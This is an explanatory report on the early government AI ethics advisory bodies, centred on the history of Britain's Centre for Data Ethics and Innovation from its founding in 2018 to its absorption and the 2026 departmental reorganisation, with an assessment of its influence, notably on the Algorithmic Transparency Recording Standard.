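# What happened to the first wave of government AI ethics bodies

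## What the first government AI ethics bodies were

Between about 2017 and 2020, governments in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region set up centres, councils, commissions and expert groups to advise them on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and data. Members came from universities, companies and civil society. At the time, AI mostly meant software that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions, such as programs that sort job applications, estimate whether a defendant will offend again, or pick the news a person sees. The bodies wrote principles, looked for gaps in the law and recommended policies.

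Some of the first government AI ethics bodies have closed, some continue under other names, and some stopped after finishing a single report. Whether a body survived is a separate question from whether it changed anything, though people often confuse the two.

### Why governments created them

Part of the answer is a run of public disputes, several of which Green (2021) lists in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in American criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Fraudulent stories spread widely on social media during that year's presidential election. In 2018 *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had harvested information from millions of Facebook users without their knowledge to target political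 adverts. Many people in the tech industry and in universities blamed these harms on a lack of ethical training and principles, and began to supply both. In one set of 36 prominent statements of AI principles that Green cites, 2 date from 2014 and 16 from 2018.

The disputes explain why "ethics" became the word for the problem, but they explain the timing less well. The British government announced its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in the Budget of November 2017, about four months before the Cambridge Analytica reports. According to the Budget text quoted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the new body's job was to "lay the foundations for AI adoption". Experts had already been asking for a similar body. The British Academy pointed out that it and the Royal Society had called in June 2017 for a national body to steward the rules on data. Belfield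 (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, credits AI researchers with proposing the CDEI and lobbying for it. Belfield worked at CSER, so this is an insider's account, but the director of a sister institute in Cambridge also described CSER as a long-standing supporter of such a centre. The scandals probably gave an existing proposal a much larger audience.

National AI strategies gave ethics a place in government plans, and appointing a committee was a standard way for a strategy to deal with it. Canada published the first funded strategy in March 2017. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a survey for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, counted 18 strategies by November 2018. The second edition (Kung, 2020) used somewhat different criteria and counted 28 by January 2020, with 18 more countries working on one. The first edition sorted the contents of the strategies into eight policy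 areas. One was "Ethical AI Standards", whose definition began with the creation of a council, committee or task force.

Ethics was seldom the main focus of these AI strategies. Of the 18 that Dutton reviewed, 15 put the most emphasis on research or industrial development. The British strategy combined the CDEI with research fellowships, more than £300 million of private investment and a separate AI Council of industry and academic figures. An ethics body was a modest part of such a plan to grow an industry, and its sponsors expected it to contribute to that growth.

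Governments also wanted to be seen to lead. In *PM's speech at Davos 2018*, May (2018) told the World Economic Forum that Britain's "world-leading" centre would work with other countries on the safe and ethical use of AI. One of her concerns was that algorithms should not perpetuate their developers' biases. When the centre got its board in November 2018, the responsible minister called it the first body of its kind anywhere. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) doubted this in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, an early comparison of several countries, because Germany's arrangements looked very similar. Their doubt was partly justified, because although Britain had announced its body first, Germany's commission started work eleven weeks before the British board was in place.

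### What governments asked of them, and in what form

The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) proposed a broad remit with three functions: to analyse and anticipate gaps in the rules, to agree and set out best practice, and to advise on specific action. Ministers argued that ethics and innovation support each other, because people who trust a technology will use it. The government's response to more than 100 submissions, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), reported that some businesses thought the plan leaned too far towards ethics, while charities and academics doubted that a centre with close links to industry could challenge bad practice. Ministers kept both aims. Many of the other bodies inherited the same two aims, which makes it harder to say afterwards what would have counted as success.

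The bodies came in four main forms.

The CDEI was a unit inside the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which sponsored it. That department was its host ministry, meaning the ministry that houses, funds or appoints a body. The centre had its own chair and board, but the chair answered to the department's Secretary of State and had to agree the work programme with them each year. An arm's-length body is more independent of its ministry, which funds it but does not run it.

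Austria chose a standing council, a group of outside experts that meets occasionally and has no fixed end date. Kung describes the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence as an advisory board of the transport and innovation ministry. In November 2018 the council produced a white paper as a step towards a national strategy. Members of such a council typically keep their jobs and rely on civil servants for support.

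Germany's Data Ethics Commission was a fixed-term body, meaning one with an end date or a single report to deliver. The governing parties' coalition agreement, quoted on the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission* page, promised a commission that would give government and parliament a policy framework for data, algorithms and AI within one year. It began work on 4 September 2018 with a list of questions from the federal government. The International Institute of Communications' *Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2020) describes its mandate as producing ethical benchmarks, guidelines and "specific recommendations for action".

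The fourth form is a body that a legislature creates by statute. The United States Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence this way, in the defence authorisation act of August 2018. A body with a statutory footing has its existence and duties laid down in an act, and only another act can formally end them. Such a body can still be temporary. Congress wrote an end date into the same act, so the American commission was also a fixed-term body. The British government called the CDEI's first form interim and promised to put the body on a statutory footing "as soon as possible".

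### Advice is not regulation

All of these were advisory bodies, which governments appoint to give advice but which have no power to make or enforce rules. Regulators have that power by law. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), replied to the consultation on the new centre, the CDEI. The ICO began by listing the laws it had a duty to promote and enforce, including the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. The ICO can investigate and fine a company that misuses personal data, while the CDEI could only recommend in a report that another body do so.

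The UK government wrote that the centre "will not, itself, regulate". It reasoned that Britain already had regulators for the sectors that use AI, and that any new powers should probably go to them. People still mistook the centre for a regulator. On the day of May's Davos speech, the innovation foundation Nesta welcomed a centre "to regulate artificial intelligence", which May had not promised.

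*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021), a paper on how to design institutions for AI, describes an "analyser" as a body that gathers evidence, finds gaps and reports on them, and gives the CDEI's survey of AI risks and opportunities by sector as an example. An "investigator" checks whether companies or public agencies obey a standard or a law. Stix thinks investigators are mostly worth having once rules are binding, since before then there is little to enforce. When the facts are not public, an analyser depends on whoever holds them, and if the same people also commissioned the work, they may shape the result, perhaps without meaning to.

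One partial remedy is information power, a legal right to obtain documents, data or systems from those being examined. A purely advisory body can have this power. Some respondents to the British consultation suggested giving the CDEI a power to request information, but the UK government found little agreement on what legal powers, if any, the centre needed at that early stage.

Liam Byrne, the opposition Labour Party's spokesman on digital policy, welcomed the centre in the House of Commons but said that if it merely wrote voluntary codes it would not stop hate speech, data breaches or unfair algorithms. The UK Parliament's *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), a news summary of the exchange, also records his objection to the lack of a statutory basis. This is a separate concern, because a centre not established by statute may not last.

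### Durability and influence

Durability is how long a body keeps its separate existence, staff, budget and remit. The test is to look for evidence of each in dated documents. A government web page can stay online for years after a council's last meeting, so a claim that a body still exists needs evidence from 2025 or 2026. A fixed-term body should be judged against its own end date, so a commission given a year to write a report has not failed just because it no longer exists in the third year.

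Influence is the traceable effect of a body's work on law, official practice, spending or later institutions. Stix links an analyser's influence to how likely decision-makers are to adopt its work. For bodies set up several years ago, we can check whether decision-makers did adopt it. The best evidence is a law, official rule or budget that follows a recommendation, together with a government document that credits the body. The evidence is stronger still if ministers had been planning something else. Similar wording without acknowledgement is weaker evidence, because the same ideas were circulating widely. Praise, press coverage and conference invitations count for very little.

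Even good evidence of influence needs careful interpretation. Governments choose the members and often the questions, so a recommendation that easily becomes law may only show that ministers got the advice they wanted. Private advice may affect policy without leaving a record. A legislature may also take up a commission's ideas years after the commission has finished its work.

A body can end, or carry on, in several ways.

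| Fate | What happens | What it means for durability |
|---|---|---|
| Expired on schedule | The body reaches its end date or delivers its report, and stops | It lasted its full term |
| Renamed | The name changes but the staff and tasks stay together | It continues, unless the remit changed as well |
| Absorbed | The separate unit ends, and some of its staff and tasks move to other units | It ends, though parts of the work may go on |
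| Abolished | A government or legislature decides to close it | It ends on a known date |
| Lapsed without a decision | Meetings stop or members' terms run out, and nobody announces a closure | It ends, often on a date one can only estimate |
| Made permanent | A temporary or interim body gains an open-ended existence | It outlasts its original term |
| Announced but never appointed | A government promises the body but names no members | It never began |

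These outcomes are sometimes hard to tell apart. A renamed body may also have a much narrower job, and absorption can look like a simple move on the organisation chart. A unit has been renamed rather than absorbed if it still has its own head, budget and remit afterwards. Lapsing is the hardest outcome to establish because the evidence is mostly a lack of visible activity, and a quiet council may just be between meetings.

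### The charge of "ethics washing"

Critics suspected early on that some of this activity was for show. Green applies the term "ethics-washing" mainly to companies, which adopt the language of ethics to defuse criticism and hold off regulation while changing little, and notes that company ethics boards generally lack the authority to veto a project. The similar charge against governments is that a council is quick and cheap to appoint and lets a minister answer demands for a law by saying that experts are looking into the matter.

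The best-known accusation of "ethics washing" came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Union's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. In 2019 he complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the final text of the group's ethics guidelines had lost its "red lines", the passages once treated as non-negotiable. Daly and colleagues, who report the episode, add that Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world. They also note that the group's next report, in June 2019, recommended prohibitions, but that nobody could yet tell whether the EU's institutions would act on them.

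That uncertainty made the charge hard to judge in 2019. It assumes that without the advisory body the government would have regulated sooner or more strictly, which nobody can observe directly. But if the charge is right, we would expect to find bodies that asked for binding rules and got no answer, and ministers who cited those bodies when they rejected legislation. The British government had offered a defence in advance, that an advisory body finds gaps so that lawmakers can fill them. If that is right, we would expect some of the advice to appear in statutes or in the duties of regulators. The charge may well be true of some governments and not others.

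## Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2018 to 2025

The CDEI lasted a little over six years as a separate unit. It got its board in November 2018, and in January 2025 its department divided the staff among other teams. No minister ever announced a decision to close it. The government dropped its plan to give the centre a statutory basis in 2021, disbanded the board in 2023 and renamed the centre in 2024. Neither these steps nor the breakup required an act of Parliament.

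### The promises of 2018

The UK government committed money to the centre in the November 2017 Budget and set out a design in a June 2018 consultation. The consultation called a statutory footing "critical in building the Centre's long-term capacity, independence and authority", but ministers had not decided what kind of statutory body they wanted. One option was an arm's-length body, which would need a separate approval process. Ministers might later add a power to request information from businesses, regulators and government departments, but they expected this to require further legislation and probably another consultation.

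The June plan also committed ministers to publishing a response to the centre's recommendations once a year. Many respondents to the consultation thought the technology was moving too fast for annual responses, and they repeatedly asked for the centre to report to Parliament. In November the government committed ministers to replying to any substantive recommendation within six months. The centre would also write an annual report on its recommendations and progress, which the Secretary of State would lay before Parliament.

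However, the final terms of reference dropped the June draft's expectation that the centre would "report regularly to Parliament" on whether the rules for data and AI were adequate. Instead, the centre would give Parliament a yearly account of its activities through the minister.

None of these promises had the force of law, and the centre had no statutory footing at its launch. It was an advisory committee of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), staffed by the department's civil servants. Most respondents wanted a statute eventually, but they broadly agreed that the centre should try out its functions first. Ministers took the same view and described the interim phase as a test. They still thought a statute was the best way to secure the centre's credibility, but would now seek one "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", provided they could get the necessary approvals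 and time in Parliament.

Ministers had good reason to wait before legislating, because nobody had run a body like this before and a badly drafted statute is hard to fix. But without a statute, the Centre depended entirely on ministers' stated intentions, which a later minister could withdraw with another statement.

### What the chair told Parliament in 2019

Roger Taylor, the first chair, appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 5 February 2019, when the board had met twice. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2019), is the best record of how the centre understood its position at the start. Taylor spent two or three days a week on the job and also held a post at Ofqual, the exams regulator. The centre had £2.5 million for the next twelve months. One MP put its total funding at £9 million over three years, and Taylor said covering everything the public might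 reasonably want would take more.

MPs asked when the statute would come. Taylor said there was little legislative time available and that "we are hoping to address this early in 2020". Vicky Ford, a Conservative MP, asked what difference it would make. Taylor did not think it would make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would act independently anyway. When Ford pressed him, he agreed that the law ought to secure an independent adviser's independence and terms of reference, but doubted that the lack of this would matter in practice.

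This was a fair description of early 2019. The board included the Bishop of Oxford and Robert Winston, well known for work on the ethics of fertility treatment, and neither was likely to give in easily to pressure. But Taylor also told the committee that, before any statute, the board's independence depended on "the behaviour of the individuals". That safeguard lasts only as long as those individuals are on the board. Taylor was answering a question about whether the centre could speak freely. Nobody on the committee asked whether it would still exist in five years, which would also depend partly on whether it had a statute.

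Taylor was blunter about the centre's powers. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, asked what powers it would have if the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, refused to cooperate. "None", Taylor replied, except to say publicly that the department had refused. Jones then described an ethics review of a police force's predictive software. The suppliers had called their algorithms commercially sensitive, so the reviewers received documents with almost everything blacked out. Taylor agreed that the centre would have to work with regulators that could demand the originals, and said it was already working with the ICO. A power to request information would be the natural first power to seek, but Taylor wanted to test the voluntary approach before asking for it.

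Jones had already tried to write the centre into the Data Protection Bill and, in the MP's words, "failed miserably". Jones had also argued that the centre belonged in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, because a unit inside one ministry would struggle to examine the others. Taylor had not had that problem so far.

The centre's funding was another weakness. Bill Grant, a Conservative MP, asked whether the centre was "at the mercy of DCMS", and Taylor answered that its budget came through that department. The Secretary of State also agreed its yearly programme and could ask it to take on a particular subject at any time. Taylor thought an independent adviser needed core funding that the government had not tied to specific projects, and expected to settle this when the centre was put on a statutory footing.

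### A different job, 2021

The government did not legislate in 2020, and on 10 September 2021 John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, announced that it no longer planned to. The government had reviewed the centre's first two years internally and consulted the public on its National Data Strategy. Whittingdale concluded that organisations needed more active help to innovate responsibly with data. The centre's main role would now be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice. It was already running pilot projects with partners in local government, transport, recruitment and social care.

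Whittingdale argued that the centre's status as an expert committee was "adequate" for this work, and ministers were not planning to put it on a statutory footing "at this time". They would also stop requiring the centre to report to Parliament separately from DCMS. MPs could examine it in the same way as any other part of the department. Whittingdale did not mention the six-month deadline for replies to recommendations.

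The statement's argument that the centre's new job did not require a statute makes sense as far as it goes. An adviser who may have to tell ministers they are wrong needs some protection from them, and a team that carries out ministers' policy needs much less. But in 2018 ministers had wanted the centre to be their authoritative source of independent advice on data and AI, and Whittingdale did not explain why they needed such advice less in 2021.

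This was probably the most important decision in the centre's history. It changed the CDEI's remit more than three years before the unit disappeared, although the name and most outward features stayed the same. From then on, the CDEI was mainly a delivery team with a panel of outside advisers.

Whittingdale announced a new advisory board at the same time. Several existing members stayed on, and the deputy chair, Edwina Dunn, became interim chair while the department looked for a permanent one. When the board closed two years later, its chair, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, was also interim.

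### A new department and no board, 2023

Early in 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the CDEI moved there from DCMS. A former senior official of the centre told The Record, in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, that staff in 2018 had assumed they would end up outside their parent department, either with a statute or as an arm's-length body. By September 2023 the centre was wholly inside DSIT.

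That month the government closed the eight-member advisory board without a public announcement. Officials added a note to the board's web page without sending an email alert to the topic's subscribers. One member told The Record that the board had expected to continue and heard "on short notice, around August" that it would not. Lawrence had "strong suspicions" beforehand, but "there was no conversation with me".

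The centre published its own account on 26 September in a blog post, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023). Staff wrote that the board's terms "have now ended" and thanked its members. Four members contributed warm farewells. Only Marion Oswald used the word "disbanding", when she said she hoped the centre would keep "its distinct identity".

Ministers were still interested in AI, but their attention and money had moved to a different part of the subject. Sunak was then preparing to host an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. The government had given £100 million to a new Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of today's AI Security Institute. This was more than ten times the sum the MPs had discussed for the CDEI's first three years. A former board member, speaking anonymously, told The Record that the taskforce was concerned with generative AI and long-term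 threats to national security, while the CDEI worked on tools that organisations were already using. The Record gave the prediction of welfare fraud as an example.

### Why the board went

The government's explanation, which a DSIT spokesperson gave to The Record, was that members had fixed terms and that the department now preferred to draw on "a broader group of expertise" without a formal board. The dates support the claim about fixed terms. Ministers announced the board on 10 September 2021, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation listed all four members who wrote farewells as serving from 2021 to 2023.

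Fixed terms explain why these eight people could leave in September 2023, but not why nobody replaced them. Ministers had recruited new members and kept several old ones two years earlier, and they could have done so again. The real reason must therefore be the preference for a pool of experts whom officials could call on when a project needed them.

A pool of experts may well give better technical advice on a particular project, since officials can pick the right specialist each time, but it is also easier to ignore than the board was. The board's members had gone through the standard public appointments process, and it kept minutes of its meetings. With a pool, officials decide whom to ask and what to ask about, and an expert who thinks officials have missed something has no regular meeting to raise it at. The anonymous member thought that the range of backgrounds on the board had "helped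 give the CDEI its independence".

Former insiders mainly blame turnover among ministers. The former senior official said that by the time the centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, its purpose had become much less clear to the government, and ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". The turnover had begun before the centre had a board. Matt Hancock signed the consultation as Secretary of State in June 2018, but Jeremy Wright signed the response in November.

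These accounts are anonymous and come from people who had lost something, so they deserve some caution, but they fit the documents. The 2018 papers describe a future statutory adviser, and the 2021 statement describes a team that serves "current government priorities". The two explanations are also compatible. When the terms ran out, it seems that nobody in office wanted the board enough to appoint another one.

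### The Office for AI, the AI Council and a new name

The government set up the CDEI together with the AI Council and the Office for AI. According to the June 2018 consultation, the AI Council was to promote the growth of the AI industry and ensure delivery of the government's deal with the industry. The Office for AI, a team of civil servants shared between DCMS and the business ministry, acted as the council's secretariat and coordinated AI policy across departments.

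Some respondents at the time thought the field was crowded and asked how the three bodies would avoid duplicating work. The UK government left much of that problem to the CDEI, which was to explain in its first strategy how it would operate alongside the other two.

The arrangement had ended by February 2024. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State at DSIT, told Parliament that the department would stop using the name "Office for AI" because AI had become central to its wider work. The trade news site UKAuthority reported that she was strengthening two other teams, the recently created AI Policy Directorate and the AI Safety Institute. The new structure it described gave no role to the AI Council, whose secretariat, the Office for AI, had lost its separate name. Some months earlier, the former CDEI official had told The Record that the Office for AI was "struggling to gain any traction with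 the government" and that its policy papers were repeatedly delayed.

On 6 February 2024, as part of the same set of changes, the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, losing "ethics" from its title. The UK government announced the change in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), writing that the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission" of developing tools that help organisations adopt AI responsibly. The new name did fit the job that Whittingdale had set in 2021 better than the old one, which described the unit's advisory role in 2018. The government also called the unit a "directorate", the ordinary word for a division of a British ministry.

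The unit had been renamed but not yet absorbed. About eight weeks later, at the end of the 2023–24 financial year, it had the equivalent of 32.9 full-time staff, according to a minister's written answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025).

### The division of January 2025

The unit announced its own end on its blog on 22 January 2025. DSIT had just expanded the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and runs shared digital services for the state, and had created an AI Opportunities Unit. According to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), the work and the people doing it would go to three places:

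- GDS took the work on responsible use of AI and data in the public sector, along with algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies.
- The AI Opportunities Unit took AI assurance, meaning the methods by which an organisation can check that an AI system works as its maker claims. It also took the Manchester Prize, a government competition for AI projects.
- DSIT's Digital Inclusion team took the staff who studied public attitudes.

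The stated reason was to put specialists close to the teams driving AI adoption. This had some merit, since a small ethics unit can easily write guidance that nobody outside it reads. Staff also promised that GDS would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. But nobody was now responsible for all of the old remit, so the centre had ended by being absorbed.

Nine months later the government gave two different accounts of what had happened to the unit. Ian Murray, a minister of state at DSIT, answered two parliamentary questions of 10 October 2025 about it. On 20 October he repeated the January announcement almost word for word, saying that the public-sector work had "joined the expanded Government Digital Service" (Parallel Parliament, *Innovation*, 2025). On 21 October, in an answer about staff numbers, he said that the unit "does not sit within" GDS and that there was "no direct equivalence"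 between its functions and those of GDS. He described the unit as "disbanded as a distinct directorate", with its functions now in "other DSIT policy teams".

The two answers are compatible only on a generous reading, in which the unit does not sit in GDS because it no longer exists, and its old tasks may not match any single GDS team. But the second question had asked how many people in GDS were doing equivalent work, and Murray had named three kinds of such work the day before. The answer of 20 October is more reliable because it agrees with what the unit's own staff wrote when they moved.

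Murray gave the figure of 32.9 for the spring of 2024 but none for any later date, either for GDS or for the rest of the department. Because of that omission and the contradiction, people outside the government cannot tell from these answers whether thirty people still do this work or only a handful.

### After the abolition of DSIT

In July 2026, in one of his first moves as prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, the department that had absorbed the unit, and divided up its work. The future home of GDS was still in question when Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) appeared on 21 July. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, assigned GDS to an enlarged DCMS, and AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. DSIT's science and innovation work went to the business department.

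| Work of the former CDEI | From January 2025 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible public-sector use of AI and data, algorithmic transparency, privacy-enhancing technologies | GDS, in DSIT | GDS, in DCMS |
| AI assurance and the Manchester Prize | AI Opportunities Unit, in DSIT | The fact sheet names no new home |
| Research on public attitudes | Digital Inclusion team, in DSIT | Probably DCMS, which now has digital inclusion |

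Two of the three parts thus appear to have returned to the department that founded the centre in 2018. DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), a chart from September, shows a Digital Inclusion and Skills directorate and places the Government Chief AI Officer and the Government Chief Data Officer within GDS. The chart covers only directorates and senior posts, so it does not show whether the old CDEI teams are still intact.

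The new arrangement also conflicts with the reasoning behind the January 2025 move, when DSIT put the ethics specialists into GDS so that they would sit beside the people promoting AI in public services. Responsibility for public-sector AI adoption has now gone to the Cabinet Office, while GDS is in DCMS. GDS had joined DSIT only in July 2024, and Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* reports that a parliamentary committee found this earlier move had caused operational delays.

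AI assurance is the hardest part to trace. It could belong with AI strategy in the Cabinet Office, or with the business department, which kept AI policy on growth, innovation and infrastructure. BCS, the professional body for computing, published a call for a government-wide focus on AI assurance in *all change in government departments for the tech sector*, so people in the field had noticed that it might be overlooked.

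Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, tried to get a full list of where each DSIT team would go. Markson (2026) reported in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* that the press had published a breakdown, but ministers had not confirmed it by early August. Onwurah saw merit in spreading technology policy across the government, but also a risk that important issues would be given lower priority. The Institute for Government, a think tank, judged that DSIT had been "a department that made sense" and that most of the changes restored the arrangements from before it existed.

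Onwurah had asked for an answer by 21 August. The Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists the ministers' joint letter under 8 September. According to a summary of the letter by the regulatory news service MLex, *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), it was still not settled where some former DSIT functions would go. These included a small number of policy areas, which ministers expected to place by the end of the month.

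## What the British centre's work changed

The CDEI's clearest legacy is a public register of algorithms used by British public bodies, which held 136 records by August 2026. The centre recommended the register in 2020 and helped design it, and about three-quarters of the records have appeared since the centre closed. The effect of its other work on law or official practice is harder to trace.

By the summer of 2021 the centre had published twelve reports. Its staff had grown from 3 to 46 and its yearly budget had risen to £4.5 million, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Two year review* (2021). Ministers had commissioned two of the reports, on online targeting and on bias in algorithmic decisions.

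### The review of online targeting

Online targeting means using data about people to choose which adverts, posts and videos each of them sees. In February 2020, the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation concluded in *Online targeting* that nobody held the large platforms properly to account for it. The companies themselves had most of the evidence about its effects.

The board wanted the government to put targeting under the "online harms" regulator that ministers were already planning, rather than restrict it. The regulator would have a code of practice and the power to demand information, and could make platforms open their data to independent researchers. The board also wanted the rules to cover advertising, and platforms to keep public archives of adverts for politics, jobs, credit, housing and age-restricted products.

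Oliver Dowden, the Secretary of State at DCMS, answered both reviews on 1 July 2021 in a *Letter to CDEI Chair Roger Taylor*. His reply came almost seventeen months after the targeting review and seven months after the bias review, so the government missed its own six-month deadline both times.

The UK government's *Appendix B* (2021) gives the details on targeting. Under the draft Online Safety Bill, Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee how platforms' recommendation systems spread illegal or harmful material. It could demand information, inspect premises and fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover. Its codes would deal with companies' systems and processes, "in line with the CDEI's recommendation". But the draft bill left out advertising. Ofcom would only have to write a report on researchers' access to data, and ministers only welcomed companies' voluntary efforts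 on advert archives.

Dowden wrote that the centre's work had "helped to significantly inform online safety policy development", but ministers would have introduced the online safety bill anyway. The centre may well have strengthened the bill's emphasis on systems over individual posts. In 2021, it mostly did not get the changes it wanted that went clearly beyond what ministers had planned.

Parliament passed the bill as the Online Safety Act in 2023. It later went further on researchers' access to information with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets ministers make regulations requiring platforms to give researchers information. The CDEI had proposed something close to this five years earlier, but by 2025 other people had pressed for it too, so the change is weak evidence of the centre's influence.

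### The review of bias in algorithmic decisions

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. Ten of its seventeen recommendations were for the government or particular departments, and the other seven for regulators. The board saw no need yet for a new regulator or act of Parliament to deal with algorithmic bias, so most of its advice could only lead to guidance, better enforcement or changes to contracts.

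Some of that was under way when Dowden replied. The equality regulator was drafting guidance on AI for public authorities and discussing it with the centre. The Department for Education had commissioned the centre to write guidance for councils that use data analytics in children's social care. The government's purchasing agency had set ethics requirements for companies selling it AI. Other parts of the reply seem to restate existing plans. Dowden answered the recommendation on diversity in the technology sector, for instance, by citing a forthcoming innovation strategy and a campaign for women that was already running.

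Recommendation 16 turned out to matter most. The board wanted to require openness from every public body that uses an algorithm with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. Each body would have to publish how it decided to use the algorithm, what type it was, how it fitted into the wider decision and what the body had done to treat people fairly. The timing helped, because the review appeared three months after a public row over an algorithm that had estimated school exam grades during the pandemic.

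In his letter, Dowden acknowledged the proposal for a mandatory duty but promised only to develop and pilot "transparency measures". The board had asked for a pilot, so this was a reasonable first step, but it left open whether publication would ever be compulsory.

### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The government launched the standard in November 2021. The CDEI had developed it with the Central Digital and Data Office, a Cabinet Office team in charge of digital policy across departments. National Technology News' *Gov national standard to tackle algorithmic bias* traced it to the bias review and described a record as having two tiers. The first briefly explains what a tool does and why the public body uses it. The second describes in more detail how the tool works and what data its developers trained it on.

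Camden Council, for example, has published a record on software that identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent. The agency that oversees vehicle tests has published one on a tool that helps it decide which garages to inspect. The Met Office has described the supercomputer behind its weather forecasts, which doesn't make the kind of decisions about individuals that worried the CDEI.

Publication was voluntary at first, and very few bodies took part. Pilots in 2022 produced six records, according to a case study by the standard's developers for OECD OPSI, an international observatory of public sector innovation. A former member of the CDEI's board complained to The Record in 2023 that ministers had not promoted the standard. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in March 2024 that the standard was not widely used. About 32 of the 87 government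 bodies it surveyed (37%) had deployed AI. Six records was very few for the whole public sector, even though not all of these bodies' tools would have needed one.

The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would become mandatory for central departments. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly, with exemptions for reasons such as national security. In May 2024, the minister Bhatti told Parliament that the first phase covered the 16 largest ministerial departments and the tax authority (Bhatti, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*).

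For most of that year the announcement made little difference. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *How is AI being used in UK government*, counted two new records in 2024 before November. That month the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted to *The Guardian* that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms. In the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*, Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to comply, explained the delay by saying that agreement "in a meeting" did not mean that teams would send in their records. Her team had to draw up a plan for working with them.

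Departments then published a batch of records on 17 December 2024. By mid-February there were almost 30 new records, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). That month the government also added the transparency requirement to the rules departments must follow when spending on technology.

In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), MPs on the Public Accounts Committee warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk, and doubted that DSIT had enough leverage over other departments. DSIT agreed that there should be more records and said progress had sped up.

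The change was sudden. According to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), 53 of the 59 records online in May 2025 were less than a year old. By July the requirement also covered arm's-length bodies that serve the public directly, according to the minister Clark (2025) in *Public Sector*. Later counts come from *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, and Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, from a private research group.

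| Date | Published records | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 6 | OECD OPSI |
| May 2024 | 6 | Government Digital Service (59 less the 53 added later) |
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| July 2025 | Over 70 | Clark |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
| August 2026 | 136 | Tesseract Academy |

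A deadline probably explains much of the growth in late 2025. Departments had until the end of the year to publish a record for every relevant tool they had identified by that March, and the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that they did. But departments identify the tools themselves, so any they overlook do not count as missing. The 136 records come from 73 bodies, and Tesseract Academy found none with more than six, which seems low for the Department for Work and Pensions.

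The rule is also narrower than the CDEI's recommendation, which covered the whole public sector. Councils and police forces are only encouraged to publish, although local government and policing were two of the four sectors the centre had studied. Some have volunteered, including Camden and West Midlands Police.

Even so, this is the best evidence that the CDEI had any influence. Ministers promised only a pilot in 2021, but in 2024 they adopted a requirement much like the one the centre had recommended. They now rely on the resulting records. When asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, Murray (2026) pointed to them in *Government Departments*. It is less clear whether the records increase public trust. GDS studied this in March 2026, but its progress page gives no findings.

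### AI assurance

The CDEI's work on AI assurance had a looser aim. The centre's *Two year review* compared AI with accountancy and cyber security, where outside checks are routine. A few companies had begun to sell similar services for AI, but nobody agreed on what a good check involved. The centre promised a "roadmap" for this market and published it in December 2021. The roadmap was meant to help companies, regulators, standards bodies and the government work out their own roles, so no single organisation was responsible for carrying it out.

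The government published a second roadmap, for "trusted third-party" assurance, in 2025. By then the CDEI's assurance staff had moved to DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit. The roadmap aimed to professionalise the market and came with an £11 million innovation fund, more than twice the CDEI's entire budget for 2021/22. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites government estimates that the assurance industry supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. With the right help, that could grow to nearly £20 billion a year.

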